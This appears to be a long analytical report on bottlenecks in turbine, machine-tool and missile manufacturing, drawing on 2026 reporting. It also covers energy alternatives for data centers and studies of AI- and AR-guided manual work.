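A foundry makes a hot-section blade by first molding it in wax around a ceramic core shaped like the cooling passages. Workers dip the wax repeatedly in ceramic slurry to build a shell, melt the wax out and pour in a molten nickel alloy under vacuum. For blades in the most demanding uses, they draw the mold slowly out of the furnace so that the metal solidifies as a single crystal. Ordinary metal consists of many crystals and tends to stretch and crack along their boundaries under heat and load. Workers then dissolve the core, X-ray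 the blade, grind the root that locks it into the rotor, drill fine holes for cooling air and add a ceramic coating to keep heat out.

A mistake at any stage can turn the blade into scrap. If there are five difficult steps and each succeeds 95% of the time, only 77% of the castings become usable blades. If better control raised each step's success rate to 98%, the share would rise to 90%, and the same furnaces would supply 17% more blades. Howmet Aerospace, a casting company, already uses AI to adjust its processes for better control, according to Quartr's *Howmet Aerospace (HWM) Investor Day 2026 summary*. More capable AI could probably raise yields further without waiting for new plants, but the gain is smaller where yields are already high.

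Few companies can do this work. According to Ritenbaugh's *Howmet CEO*, Howmet is the world's largest maker of gas turbine blades. It supplies GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi, the three companies that dominate the market for large turbines. The other main supplier is Precision Castparts. Stephen Lynch, director of Penn State's gas turbine center, says in *Turbine Manufacturing is a Limiting Factor in the AI Datacenter Build Out* (Sahota, 2026) that fewer countries can make single-crystal blades than nuclear warheads.

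The same foundries cast blades for jet engines, and those are also in short supply. Aviation Week's *HPT Blade Supply Crunch Slows CFM56 Overhauls* reports that a lack of blades is keeping the CFM56, a common airliner engine, in the repair shop for longer. A foundry that gives more furnace time to power plant blades may therefore delay engine repairs for airlines.

Rotors are the other main bottleneck. They start as very large steel or alloy forgings that only a handful of forges worldwide can make. Two experts at EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, report in POWER Magazine's *Gas Turbine Supply Chain Bottlenecks Could Reshape the Generation Mix in 2030* that some manufacturers have shipped large turbines without rotors or blades and installed them later on site, so that the rest of the construction could continue. A new supplier may not help much if it already works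 for another turbine maker. It also has to prove that its parts are sound, which takes longest for single-crystal blades, and defects often appear only once a part is in service.

Foundries are expanding. Howmet spent a record $453 million on plant and equipment in 2025 and added about 1,500 workers, according to MarketBeat (2026), which warns of difficulties as the new plants start up. Long-term contracts with customers support the investment. Sahota says casting infrastructure takes a decade to build. That seems long for a company with existing expertise but could be realistic for one starting from nothing.

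Some customers want their own foundries. GE Aerospace, the jet-engine company that separated from GE Vernova in 2024, is buying the castings maker CPP for $11.75 billion and expects to close the deal in the second half of 2027. The purchase will not add capacity until GE Aerospace also expands CPP. Elon Musk has suggested that SpaceX and Tesla will probably have to make turbine blades themselves, which would eventually add capacity.

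### The order books

At the end of June 2026, GE Vernova had 116 gigawatts (GW) of gas turbines under contract, of which 53 GW were firm orders and 63 GW were slot reservations (Turbomachinery Magazine, *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW*, 2026). Siemens Energy had a backlog of 69 GW, and Mitsubishi had 35 GW of large-frame machines (Jaffe, *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars*, 2026). The Siemens Energy figure excludes reservations, so the company had a larger backlog of firm orders than GE Vernova.

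GE Vernova had 122 GW under contract at the end of September and expected at least 130 GW by the end of the year (GE Vernova, 2026). The total under contract had grown by 6 GW in three months, compared with 16 GW in the previous quarter. If the company shipped 5 GW, in line with its production target, it signed about 11 GW of new contracts, down from 20 GW. Its chief executive, Scott Strazik, told investors that orders and reservations had slowed (Martucci, 2026).

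Siemens Energy predicted in June that its orders and reservations would reach 90 to 100 GW by the end of September, according to S&P Global's *Siemens Energy lifts global gas turbine outlook on data center demand* (2026). In November it announced record results for the year, and its profit margin more than doubled to 12.4%, according to Windkraft-Journal's *Alle Finanzziele erreicht* (2026).

GE Vernova's published targets allow an estimate of its queue. The company planned to reach a rate of 20 GW a year in the third quarter of 2026, 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030. At a constant 20 GW a year, the 116 GW would take 5.8 years. The table shows the effect of the planned increases, assuming 27 GW in 2029.

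| Period | Deliveries | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|
| July 2026 to December 2027 | 30 GW | 86 GW |
| 2028 | 24 GW | 62 GW |
| 2029 | 27 GW | 35 GW |
| 2030 | 30 GW | 5 GW |
| First two months of 2031 | 5 GW | 0 |

This matches *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026), which reported that the company was taking reservations in July for delivery in 2031. With 130 GW under contract at the end of 2026, deliveries on the same schedule would continue until almost the end of 2031.

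The estimate depends on the company meeting its targets. It shipped only 3 GW in the second quarter of 2026, an annual rate of 12 GW. At that rate, shipping the 116 GW would take nearly ten years. But some reservations may never become orders. If buyers gave up a third of them, the queue would clear about eight months sooner.

The other makers' lead times are less clear. Siemens Energy put its wait at about three years, although its backlog equaled about four and a half years of output at the 15 to 16 GW it expected to deliver in its 2026 financial year. Rising output would explain part of the difference, and some customers may have asked for later delivery. A Siemens Energy sales executive had said in April that production was sold out and that the company was filling orders for 2030 and 2031, according to *Data centers drive US gas turbine backlog* (Womack, 2026). Mitsubishi's regional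 head, Javier Cavada, put the wait at five years or more, up from two just after the pandemic, according to S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026).

Buyers spend most of these waits in a queue behind other customers' orders. The wait was two years just after the pandemic, when demand was weak, so making a turbine takes roughly two years at most, and at least three of Mitsubishi's five years are queue time. Lynch points out that a combined-cycle plant also needs equipment that turns exhaust heat into steam, which adds a lot of time, and a complete plant can take two to seven years.

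### Why the makers expand slowly

Worldwide orders for gas turbines passed 100 GW in 2025, the second-highest total on record after the peak of an American boom in the early 2000s. In the United States, makers booked 51 GW of heavy-duty turbines, compared with an average of less than 10 GW a year over the previous two decades, according to *Global gas turbine demand enters new growth cycle* (Luckow, 2026).

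GE bought most of the French company Alstom's power business in 2015, shortly before demand for large turbines fell. In October 2018 it wrote off about $22 billion of the value it had recorded for its power division, much of it from that purchase. The division also cut 12,000 jobs, according to the newsletter abhayterminal. A speaker quoted in POWER Magazine's *Gas Power’s Boom Sparks a Turbine Supply Crunch* said gas turbines "were dead" as late as 2022 and 2023.

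Turbine makers also fear being left with idle factories. Wood Mackenzie puts the industry's capacity at 60 to 70 GW a year, against orders of 110 GW in late 2025, according to Energy Central's *Gas turbine prices soar 195% as market faces supply-demand crisis*. Luckow expects expansion plans to raise capacity by about 30% by 2030, to between 78 and 91 GW. He also expects new gas plants to peak at 96 GW in 2030 and then settle at around 60 GW a year, which would leave between a quarter and a third of the enlarged capacity idle. Siemens Energy, by contrast, forecasts 110 to 120 GW a year.

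Mitsubishi aims to double its 2024 capacity, but its finance chief, Hiroshi Nishio, cautioned in August that this did not mean it was immediately seeking twice as many orders. Strazik denied that orders would peak in 2026 but said he needed more time to judge demand for 2032. Moses Sutton, an analyst at BNP Paribas, thinks GE Vernova will carry out its 30 GW plan only if future orders firm up.

Turbine makers have some protection against a slump in AI spending. Christian Bruch, who runs Siemens Energy, said that other customers had put off decisions because so much capacity was going to American data centers. If AI companies canceled their orders, some of these customers could take their places in the queue, though perhaps at lower prices.

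Scarcity also makes turbines more profitable, which could discourage makers from expanding. Wood Mackenzie expects prices to reach $600 per kilowatt in 2027, up 195% from 2019. Suppose a maker sells 20 GW a year at that price and each kilowatt costs $400 to make. It earns $4 billion a year. If expanding to 30 GW pushed the price down to $500, it would earn $3 billion, before paying for the new factory. Even ignoring the cost of the factory, expansion would raise its profit only if the price stayed above about $533. A maker that expects its rivals to expand has less reason to hold back, because the price would fall anyway and it would also lose sales.

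The companies are returning large sums to shareholders. In October 2026, GE Vernova's board doubled its limit on share buybacks to $20 billion, and in November Siemens Energy announced a further buyback of up to €9 billion. Siemens Energy's expansion of American manufacturing, which includes grid equipment, is costing a little over $1 billion. These sums suggest that a lack of cash is not limiting the companies' output. They do not prove that the companies are deliberately keeping turbines scarce, since more assembly halls would add little output while blades and rotors are in short supply.

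GE Vernova is raising output considerably. It had installed about 325 new machines in its existing turbine factories by mid-2026 and expected to have about 400 by the end of the year. Going from 20 GW in 2026 to 30 GW in 2030 would raise output by 50% in four years, a pace that doubles it in about seven. A government could probably speed this up by guaranteeing purchases into the 2030s, but the guarantee would have to cover foundries and forges too. The Trump administration was already discussing higher output with the company in January, according to Bloomberg Government's *GE Vernova and Trump Team in Talks on Making More Gas Turbines* (2026).

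Manufacturers could also make more turbines by redesigning them. Siemens Energy reports that customers will pay extra for early delivery and now care more about speed than efficiency. A cooler-running turbine would burn more fuel but could use simpler blades that more foundries can cast. AI could shorten the design work, but the manufacturer would still need a rotor and would still have to build and test the machine.

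### Smaller turbines and piston engines

Some data-center companies have rented small, existing turbines, which has been the quickest alternative to waiting for large ones. Elon Musk's company xAI opened its Colossus data center in Memphis in 2024 after about four months of work, running it partly on trailer-mounted gas turbines. By the spring of 2025, environmental lawyers had counted 35 of them on the site, with a combined capacity of about 420 megawatts (MW). Renting avoids the factory queue, but the supply of rental turbines is limited.

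New small turbines have a separate queue. Aeroderivative turbines, which are based on aircraft engines, compete with airlines for parts and factory space. Data centers and utilities compete for machines of 30 to 100 MW. Orders for turbines under 20 MW reached a record in 2025.

The shortage has attracted new suppliers. In December 2025 Boom Supersonic, a company developing a supersonic airliner, sold 29 turbines of 42 MW each to Crusoe, a data-center builder, for $1.25 billion, or about $1,030 per kilowatt. The first deliveries were planned for 2027. The price was well above Wood Mackenzie's average, and Boom had not yet put the turbine into production. Lynch cautions more generally that nobody has run such engines in this role long enough to know how long they will last. The Italian manufacturer Ansaldo Energia is also returning to the American market after more than 30 years, as Patel (2026)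 reports in *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*.

Gas-fired piston engines work like those in trucks and ships but drive generators. The pipeline company Williams combined them with small turbines in Socrates, a 400 MW project for Meta's data centers in Ohio. Williams announced the project in March 2025 and planned to start supplying power in the second half of 2026. It put the cost at $1.6 billion, or about $4,000 per kilowatt, which covers complete plants and their gas supply, not just the engines.

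Buyers also have to wait for large piston engines. In 2025 the Finnish company Wärtsilä sold 282 MW of them to an American data center for delivery in 2027. In *The Great Power Up*, the law firm Foley & Lardner describes the markets for piston engines and gas turbines as even tighter than the market for large transformers.

### Fuel cells, solar panels and batteries

A fuel cell makes electricity from gas through a chemical reaction, without burning it. Bloom Energy, the main American supplier of fuel cells to data centers, assembles them from small modules, so a factory can mass-produce them and crews can install them quickly. In July 2025 Bloom promised to power an entire Oracle data center within 90 days, and it later said that the first installation had taken 55 days.

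In January 2026 the utility AEP agreed to pay $2.65 billion, or at least $2,900 per kilowatt, for most of a 900 MW option on Bloom's fuel cells, intended for a site in Wyoming. Bloom's factories could make about 1 GW a year in 2025, and the company planned to double that by the end of 2026. An order the size of AEP's option would use most of a year's output at the 2025 rate. Bloom can deliver fuel cells quickly while it has spare capacity, but a few large customers could create a queue.

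Solar panels with batteries need no turbines. In 2025 Crusoe and the battery recycler Redwood Materials powered a small data center in Nevada with 12 megawatts of panels and 63 megawatt-hours of used car batteries. They built the system in four months, but it supported only about 2,000 AI chips.

A project in Abu Dhabi is closer to the scale of a large gas plant. In January 2025 the state-owned developer Masdar and a local utility announced that they would combine 5.2 GW of solar panels with 19 GWh of batteries to supply 1 GW around the clock. They planned to finish in 2027 and put the cost at about $6 billion, or $6,000 per kilowatt of constant power. That is more than any of the gas projects cost to build, but the solar plant needs no fuel.

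In 2025 the world's factories could make more than 1,000 GW of solar panels a year, well above what buyers installed. At the Abu Dhabi ratio, an extra 300 GW of panels would provide about 58 GW of constant power in an equally sunny place, almost as much as the turbine industry's yearly capacity. The panels would also need about 1,100 gigawatt-hours of batteries, so battery makers would have to expand or sell less to carmakers.

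Land is also a limit. Sahota's figures imply about six acres per megawatt of panels, so supplying a constant 500 MW would take around 15,600 acres (24 square miles), and more in a cloudier region. A special economic zone on empty desert, like those in *AI 2027*, could provide the space, but the project would still need electricians and many transformers.

Owners can also get more power from their existing plants. Many utilities are keeping old plants open or upgrading their turbines, for example by spraying a fine mist into the incoming air to cool it. EPRI is studying upgrades that might raise output by more than 10%. Some operators instead postpone maintenance, which keeps plants running for now but makes a breakdown more likely.

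## Machine tools and precision weapon parts today

Turbine makers, missile plants and robot factories all need machine tools, as arms plants did in 1940. Computers now guide most new machine tools, so each machinist can produce far more than in 1940. But more than half of the machine tools American factories buy come from abroad, and missile makers depend on some parts and materials that only one or two companies can supply.

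### What computers changed

In the 1950s, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed numerical control for the US Air Force. A punched tape, and later a computer, replaced the machinist's hands on the controls. In today's computer numerical control (CNC), a programmer starts with a three-dimensional model of the part, chooses the cutters and plans their paths. Software turns the plan into a list of positions and speeds. The machine's controller follows the list by driving a motor on each axis and constantly correcting each axis's position.

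A three-axis milling machine moves the cutter sideways, forward and back, and up and down. A five-axis machine also tilts and turns the cutter or the part. It can machine five sides of a block, or follow the curve of a turbine blade, in a single clamping. This saves time and improves accuracy, because every new clamping can introduce a small error.

The program controls the cutting, but people still do much of the setup, inspection and repair. For a new part, a machinist bolts down a fixture, loads the cutters, measures their lengths and locates the part with a probe. The machinist then runs the first part slowly, because a wrong setting can drive the cutter into a clamp and wreck the machine. An inspector measures the result, and the machinist corrects the settings. Later parts need less attention, but someone still has to replace worn cutters and clear jammed metal chips. When a bearing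 fails, a technician has to take the machine apart. Robots can load parts and some machines can check their own work, though this equipment pays off mainly on long runs.

AI could take over the programming fairly easily. An order for 60 valve bodies might need 16 hours of programming at a desk, 8 hours of setup at the machine and 40 minutes of cutting per part. Setup and cutting would occupy the machine for 48 hours. With instant programming, the first part would be ready two working days sooner, but the machine would make no more parts per month. If AI also found a cutting path that took 30 minutes per part, the order would need only 38 hours on the machine, which could then make 26% more parts.

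An article in the trade magazine Cutting Tool Engineering draws on an industry survey to describe American shops as very good at making one complex part perfectly but less used to making thousands of identical parts on a tight deadline. Some respondents also blamed specifications that require outdated processes and materials. AI could help rewrite these specifications, but the customer would still have to approve the changes.

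A Pentagon official told the House Armed Services Committee (2026) in March that more than 400,000 defense manufacturing jobs were open. That is roughly the number of vacancies in all American manufacturing in 2025, so the figure probably covers much more than defense.

### Where machine tools come from

China now makes more than a third of the world's machine tools. The figures in the table are from VDW's *Marktbericht 2025* (2026), the yearly market report of the German machine tool builders' association. They cover complete machines, in billions of euros.

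| Country | Production, 2025 | Consumption, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 27.2 | 23.4 |
| Germany | 9.5 | 4.6 |
| Japan | 7.6 | about 2.5 |
| United States | 6.2 | 10.2 |
| Italy | 5.8 | 3.7 |

The United States exported €1.5 billion of the machine tools it made and imported €5.5 billion worth, or 54% of what it bought. Germany and Japan each supplied about €1.3 billion of the imports. VDW writes that the United States relies on imports for high-quality equipment because it has few domestic suppliers. VDW represents the exporters, but the trade figures support its claim.

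The United States was still the largest producer of machine tools in the early 1980s. Its builders kept long order backlogs to carry them through slumps, so customers often waited a year or more. Japanese builders sold simpler, standardized CNC machines and could deliver them within weeks. During the 1982 recession, a strong dollar made these imports even cheaper. Many American builders also belonged to conglomerates that had invested too little in them. Annual sales fell from $5 billion in 1981 to $2 billion in 1983, and half of the country's machine tool firms closed between 1982 and 1987. Warner & Swasey, the wartime lathe builder, had four owners in eleven years before the last one decided to close it.

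European machine tool builders have more room to expand today than American builders had in 1940. German output was €12.5 billion in 2019, and returning to that level would add €3 billion a year, more than half of what the United States imports. Some of the workers have probably left since then, but most of the factories still exist. Chinese builders have overcapacity and short delivery times, according to VDW, but their machines would be of little use to American arms makers in a conflict with China.

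A very large build-up would still exceed the spare capacity. To double its purchases using imports alone, the United States would need another €10.2 billion of machines a year. That equals a quarter of world exports, or 80% of Germany and Japan's combined exports.

American machine tool orders passed $1 billion in September 2026, double the total a year earlier, according to American Machinist's *Machine Tool Orders Topped $1B in September* (2026). The industry's main American trade show, held in September of even-numbered years, probably inflated that month's figure, but orders for the year to date were also up 45%. Quality Magazine's *US Machinery Orders Outstripping Shipments. What Happens Next?* (2026) reported in June that machinery orders in general were growing faster than shipments and lead times were getting longer.

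Dealers often have standard lathes and small machining centers in stock, but builders usually make high-precision grinders and large five-axis machines to order, so buyers wait for months. If a builder with a six-month backlog gets 45% more orders and raises deliveries by 20%, after a year its lead time will have grown to seven and a half months.

Machine tool builders also depend on a few specialized parts. The spindle is the shaft that holds and turns the cutter, and its bearings must turn with almost no wobble at thousands of revolutions a minute. Ball screws turn a motor's rotation into straight movement, using steel balls that roll in a finely ground groove. Making that groove takes a precision grinder, which also contains ball screws and a spindle. Most controllers come from a few companies, such as FANUC in Japan and Siemens in Germany. Robot makers buy similar bearings and motors,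 so they would compete with machine tool builders for parts during a rapid build-up of robots.

In September 2025 the Commerce Department began investigating whether imports of robots and industrial machinery threaten national security, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025). The investigation covers CNC machining centers, lathes and grinders. A tariff might eventually encourage American production, but it would first make machines more expensive for the factories that need them.

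### Inside a Patriot interceptor

The PAC-3 MSE, the newest interceptor for the Patriot air defense system, destroys ballistic missiles by crashing into them. Small Wars Journal puts its price at $3.9 million. Lockheed Martin assembles the interceptor, but other companies make many of the parts.

The metal structure includes castings and forgings, and toolmakers have to make the molds and dies before the first part can be produced. Each part may then go to separate firms for heat treatment, machining, coating and X-ray inspection. If a forging passes through five firms, and each has a three-week queue and needs two working days to do its work, the part takes 17 weeks, 15 of them spent waiting. Better scheduling could shorten the wait considerably if some of the firms have spare capacity.

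The rocket motor is harder to speed up. Workers mix an oxidizer called ammonium perchlorate with aluminum powder and a rubbery binder. They pour the mixture into an insulated case and leave it to harden in an oven, usually for days. They then X-ray the motor, because a crack or bubble can make it burn too fast and explode. The nozzle's throat must be made of heat-resistant material to survive the exhaust. Safety rules limit how much propellant a building can hold, so raising output may require new buildings spaced far apart.

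The seeker is a small radar in the nose that guides the interceptor during the last seconds of flight. Technicians have to align and calibrate each one in a special test chamber, and the number of chambers can limit output.

| Part or material | American suppliers |
|---|---|
| PAC-3 MSE seeker | Boeing |
| Solid rocket motors | Northrop Grumman and L3Harris, plus some newer firms |
| Spherical aluminum powder | One qualified manufacturer |
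| Nozzle throat material | None, only a shrinking stockpile |

The information on the powder and the nozzle material comes from *The missile supply chain crisis in numbers*, by the consulting firm AlixPartners. The same few suppliers provide the motors for many other American missiles, from the shoulder-fired Stinger to the Minuteman III nuclear missile.

The United States had six makers of solid rocket motors in 2000 and only two by 2015, according to ISS Tracker's *Missile production push runs into solid rocket motor bottleneck*. Having two large makers gives less protection than it seems to. The data company Govini, quoted by Breaking Defense (2026), found that both rely on the same handful of suppliers for essential components, so one factory fire could stop production at both. In October 2025, a fatal explosion struck a Tennessee plant belonging to the explosives maker Accurate Energetic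 Systems.

Budget documents generally give a lead time for the whole missile, not for each part. *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, splits this time into stages. For the JASSM, an air-launched cruise missile, the Pentagon expects to sign a contract six months after the fiscal year begins. The first missile arrives 36 months later, and the rest of the order takes another 11 months. The 36 months include time waiting in the queue as well as time making the missile. CSIS's *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?* gives a manufacturing lead time of 25 to 51 months for the Pentagon's most advanced missiles as a group.

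### The expansion after the war with Iran

The United States had about 2,330 PAC-3 MSE interceptors before the 2026 war with Iran and used 1,060 to 1,430 of them in a 39-day campaign, according to CSIS estimates cited by Small Wars Journal. Lockheed was making about 650 a year, and roughly half went to allies. With the remaining half, the United States would need three to four and a half years to replace the interceptors it used. But American forces received only 172 Patriot interceptors in fiscal year 2026, according to Axios' *Iran war drives multi-year missile defense gap* (2026).

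The Pentagon had already agreed with manufacturers to expand production. The table lists output and targets from the two CSIS studies, along with the dates when the missiles requested for fiscal year 2027 should start to arrive. THAAD interceptors stop ballistic missiles at higher altitudes than Patriot interceptors do, and the Tomahawk is a long-range cruise missile.

| Missile | Recent yearly output | Planned yearly capacity | First delivery from 2027 order |
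|---|---|---|---|
| PAC-3 MSE | 600 to 650 | 2,000 by 2030 | May 2029 |
| THAAD | 96 | 400 | Mid-2029 |
| Tomahawk | Under 200 | More than 1,000 | March 2030 |

Raising PAC-3 MSE output from 650 to 2,000 in four years means doubling it about every two and a half years. That is much slower than the one-year doubling in *AI 2027*, even though the PAC-3 MSE is a single existing product that the government badly wants.

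Some experts consider the targets too low. Tom Karako, who leads a missile defense project at CSIS, notes that officials set them in January, before the war (Defense One, 2026). The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, estimates that American and allied forces fired about 1,738 interceptors of various types at 622 Iranian missiles in the first four days. That is almost as many interceptors as Lockheed plans to make in all of 2030.

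Final assembly does not seem to be the main limit. According to CSIS, Lockheed's existing plant and tooling could make 2,000 PAC-3 MSEs a year if the company ran extra shifts, hired more people and got enough parts. Lockheed is nevertheless building new facilities as part of a $9 billion investment across its missile programs. Jobs at its plant in Camden, Arkansas, should rise by 50% while PAC-3 MSE output triples, so the company apparently expects to produce much more per worker.

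The contracts for parts came after the contract for the missile. In July 2026 the Pentagon raised Lockheed's award to as much as $58.6 billion. L3Harris received a $4.7 billion deal in September (Giangreco, 2026, *L3Harris gets $4.7 billion deal to help boost Patriot interceptor production*). In October, Boeing won $14.7 billion to triple seeker output (Singsit, 2026, *Boeing nets $14.7bn contract to triple PAC-3 MSE seeker output*). That contract runs for seven years (American Machinist, 2026, *Lockheed Sends $14.7B to Boeing for Missile Seekers*). Northrop Grumman got $1.6 billion in November to make more rocket motors and related components (Singsit, 2026, *Northrop Grumman secures $1.6bn PAC-3 MSE propulsion order*).

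These dates may overstate the delay, because some suppliers had started investing earlier. The government and Lockheed have also used contracts that let work begin before the parties agree on a final price, which avoids delays like the one over Bullard's lathes in 1951.

Manufacturers and outside experts disagree about what limits solid rocket motor output. CSIS's *Solid Rocket Motors for Missile Defense* stresses irregular demand and complicated supply chains. ISS Tracker's summary of the study lists propellant ingredients, nozzles, inspection capacity and specialized workers as weak points. The study's sponsors included Ursa Major and X-Bow, two newer motor makers that would benefit if the Pentagon brought in more suppliers. Northrop, one of the two established makers, says its motor capacity is "online to support the need" and asks for longer contracts (ISS Tracker's *Northrop Grumman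 says industry ready to scale solid rocket production*). It acknowledges that its material suppliers have to expand too.

The consulting firm BCG argues that existing defense plants are not working at full capacity, and advises managers to look for idle shifts, scrap at bottleneck machines, and finished goods awaiting inspection or customer approval. BCG sells this kind of advice, but government auditors found a good example at Lockheed. The company can make only six or seven of the Navy's new hypersonic missiles a year, about half of the planned 12, according to a Government Accountability Office (GAO) report described by DefenseScoop (2026). GAO had earlier blamed "missing, inconsistent and unclear work standards". AI could probably write and check work instructions much faster than people, so it might largely remove this delay.

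Money could also become a limit. CSIS notes that the Pentagon asked for 3,203 PAC-3 MSEs in fiscal year 2027, but 92% of them depend on a separate spending bill that may not pass. In the other study, CSIS concluded that "the problem today isn't money; it's time". The Pentagon's inspector general seems to agree, writing that the war revealed bottlenecks in resupply and that industry needs "significant lead time" to expand, as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran*. President Trump, by contrast, said in September that the country had more munitions than it could ever think of using.

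### Why qualification takes time

Before a new supplier can ship rocket motors, it has to qualify, which means proving that its parts meet the requirements and that it can make them the same way every time. The consulting firm Deloitte lists testing and qualification as one of the limits on how fast the military can replace its weapons.

More people and equipment shorten some of the tests. If a customer wants to be 90% confident that at least 95% of the motors work, the supplier has to fire 45 in a row without a failure, since 0.95⁴⁵ is just under 10%. This takes about five months with one test stand that fires two motors a week, and less than two months with three stands.

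Extra labor does not shorten an aging test. The military may store a missile for 20 years, during which the propellant can harden and crack. Engineers speed up the aging by heating sample motors. As a rule of thumb, chemical reactions run twice as fast for every 10°C increase in temperature, so aging at 60°C is 16 times as fast as at 20°C, and simulating 20 years takes 15 months. At 80°C it would take less than four months, but the propellant might break down in ways it never would in storage. If a motor fails near the end of the test, the supplier may have to change the recipe and start again.

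AI might predict aging well enough to replace some of these tests, though engineers would need results from real motors to check the predictions. AI could also find problems before a test begins, which would prevent some restarts.

A government at war can accept less proof. If it expects to fire a motor within a year, it only needs to know that the motor will last that long, which a test at 60°C can show in about 23 days. It can put the motors into service while the longer test continues. During the 1991 Gulf War, American engineers developed the GBU-28, a bomb for attacking deep bunkers, in about a month. They made the casings from surplus howitzer barrels to avoid waiting for new forgings, and the Air Force used the bomb in combat after only a couple of tests.

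Too little testing can also cause delays. The US Navy entered the Second World War with the Mark 14 torpedo, which it had hardly tested with live warheads because each torpedo was so expensive. The torpedoes ran too deep, and many exploded early or not at all. The Navy needed almost two years to find and correct all the faults.

### Simpler missiles

The Pentagon is also buying weapons designed for quick production. Anduril, a newer arms company, signed an agreement in May 2026 and expects to deliver its first 1,000 ground-launched Barracuda-500M cruise missiles in 2027. A Tomahawk order takes 34 months from contract to first delivery. The LUCAS attack drone, which American engineers copied from an Iranian design, took 18 months to develop and costs $55,000. These weapons cannot do everything expensive ones can, and CSIS cautions that the new companies still need more factory space and reliable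 suppliers.

The Army wants an interceptor that costs less than $1 million. It asked companies for information in May 2026 and planned the first live firings for that fall. It is also dividing the interceptor into sections and buying the rights to their designs, so that it can give the same section to several manufacturers if one falls behind.

A cheaper interceptor can be less reliable and still be useful. If each has an 80% chance of hitting and their failures are unrelated, firing two gives a 96% chance that at least one hits. AI could help design such weapons around parts that are easy to get. But the Army would need twice as many motors, and if these use solid propellant, they would need the same scarce ingredients as the Patriot.

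## Human workers directed by AI

AI-directed labor is manual work that AI systems plan and guide people through step by step. It requires no new robots, so it could begin as soon as AI can follow what a worker is doing and work out what should come next. In the scenario *AI 2027*, many people who lost their jobs to AI build factories on an AI system's instructions. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough note from a group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, estimates that AI-directed labor could raise physical output about tenfold.

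### From camera to instruction

Suppose a former office worker is wiring a control cabinet for a factory motor. Glasses with a camera and a microphone send pictures and sound to an AI system, which compares the pictures with the wiring diagram and detects that the worker has mounted the circuit breakers but not connected them. The system highlights a terminal in the worker's view and names the wire that goes there. If the worker's hand moves toward the wrong terminal, the system sounds a warning. A screwdriver with a sensor then indicates whether the screw is tight enough.

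After the last connection, a test meter sends its readings to the system, and a qualified electrician checks the cabinet before anyone switches on the power. The system updates the schedule for the whole site. If a breaker has not arrived, the system can move the worker to another job and search for a replacement part.

Researchers have built small versions of several of these steps. *Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents* (Bellos, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a headset assistant that starts with a map of the steps in a task and uses a camera to track which step the user has reached. If the user does something out of order or takes too long, the assistant asks whether anything is wrong.

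*TanCRAFT* (Mokhtar, Doorenbos et al., 2026) describes a system designed to prevent mistakes in a tangram, a puzzle in which people arrange seven flat pieces into a shape. The system uses an overhead camera to follow the hands and pieces, and tracks which pieces each part of the shape still needs. It predicts where a moving piece will go over the next second or so, and warns the user if the piece is heading for a part that has no room for it. On recordings of people working without these early warnings, the system anticipated 77% of the mistakes, but more than half of its warnings were false alarms.

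A guidance system also has to stay silent when the worker doesn't need help. *FLUID* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied recordings of people guiding others through physical tasks. When users depended on the guide for each step, 66% of completed steps called for a comment from the guide, compared with only 13% when users had seen the instructions beforehand. Announcing every next step would therefore annoy experienced workers, though it would help beginners.

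Spotting errors has been harder for AI than giving instructions. *GuideMe* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on videos of cooking, exercise and handling objects. The models gave reasonable instructions but consistently failed to notice and correct mistakes. Stronger models have come out since. In *AI-based worker guidance in assembly and disassembly operations* (2026), a system recommended the right next step 76 to 84% of the time. Even at 84%, a job with 30 steps would produce about five wrong recommendations. The study concludes that this accuracy is good enough for advice that a worker can ignore, but not for automatic control.

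Factories and building sites are also harder places to work than a laboratory. *From Seeing to Acting* (2026) lists gloves, dust, oil, noise, blocked views, unreliable connections and outdated written procedures among the conditions that smart glasses would have to handle.

### Design, scheduling and inspection

AI can also raise output without directing workers, by designing parts, programming machine tools, scheduling work, checking finished products and searching for suppliers with spare capacity. Most of this is desk work, which AI already does well, and a firm can use AI for it without putting cameras on its staff.

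Better scheduling could help even highly skilled workers get more done. Suppose an electrician works 40 hours a week but spends 12 of them waiting for parts, a lift or another crew. If better scheduling cuts the waiting to four hours, working time rises from 28 hours to 36, a gain of 29%. The electrician would not have to work faster, but the missing parts would have to be available somewhere.

Inspection can also go much faster. Sanei and Moreu (2026), in *Human-Augmented Reality Interaction in Rebar Inspection*, asked 30 people to check the spacing of the steel bars that reinforce concrete. With a headset that displayed guidance over the bars, they needed 68% less time than with traditional methods and were just as accurate. Faster inspection also saves the project time if the crew cannot pour the concrete until the inspector has finished.

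### Experiments with guided workers

Most experiments on guided manual work use augmented reality (AR), which overlays instructions on the worker's view. Many of the systems follow a fixed script and contain little or no AI, but the experiments still show how much people gain from getting the correct instruction when they need it.

In *Enhancing Performance in Bolt Torque Tightening*, Fau, Ghobrial and colleagues (2025) gave laboratory staff a headset and a wrench that the system could track. In *Augmented Reality for Manual Manufacturing Operations*, Massa, Farese and colleagues (2025) had students and professors simulate assembling aircraft wiring. In *Real-time Noise-Resilient Augmented Reality for Sustainable Industrial Maintenance in Industry 5.0*, Islam, Abdullah and Al-Kateeb (2026) guided complete beginners through replacing the seal on a water pump.

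Two other experiments tested people from the relevant trade. Li, Kreimeier and colleagues (2026) tested nurses in a simulated knee operation, using cameras to locate the instruments (*Multi-Camera AR Guidance System for Surgical Instrument Handling and Assembly*). Gürerk, Bohné and Alvarez Alonso (2025) had car-repair apprentices fix damaged windshields and repeat the job four weeks later (*Productivity and learning effects of augmented reality head-mounted displays*).

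| Study | People and task | Compared with | Time with guidance | Errors with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fau and colleagues | 34, tightening bolts | Paper | 46% less | None, while 68% of people made errors with paper |
| Islam and colleagues | 20, pump seal | Conventional manual | 30% less | 51% fewer |
| Mokhtar and colleagues | 20, tangram | No guidance | 23% less | 0.9 per round instead of 4.9 |
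| Li and colleagues | 29, surgical instruments | Paper | 21% less | About the same |
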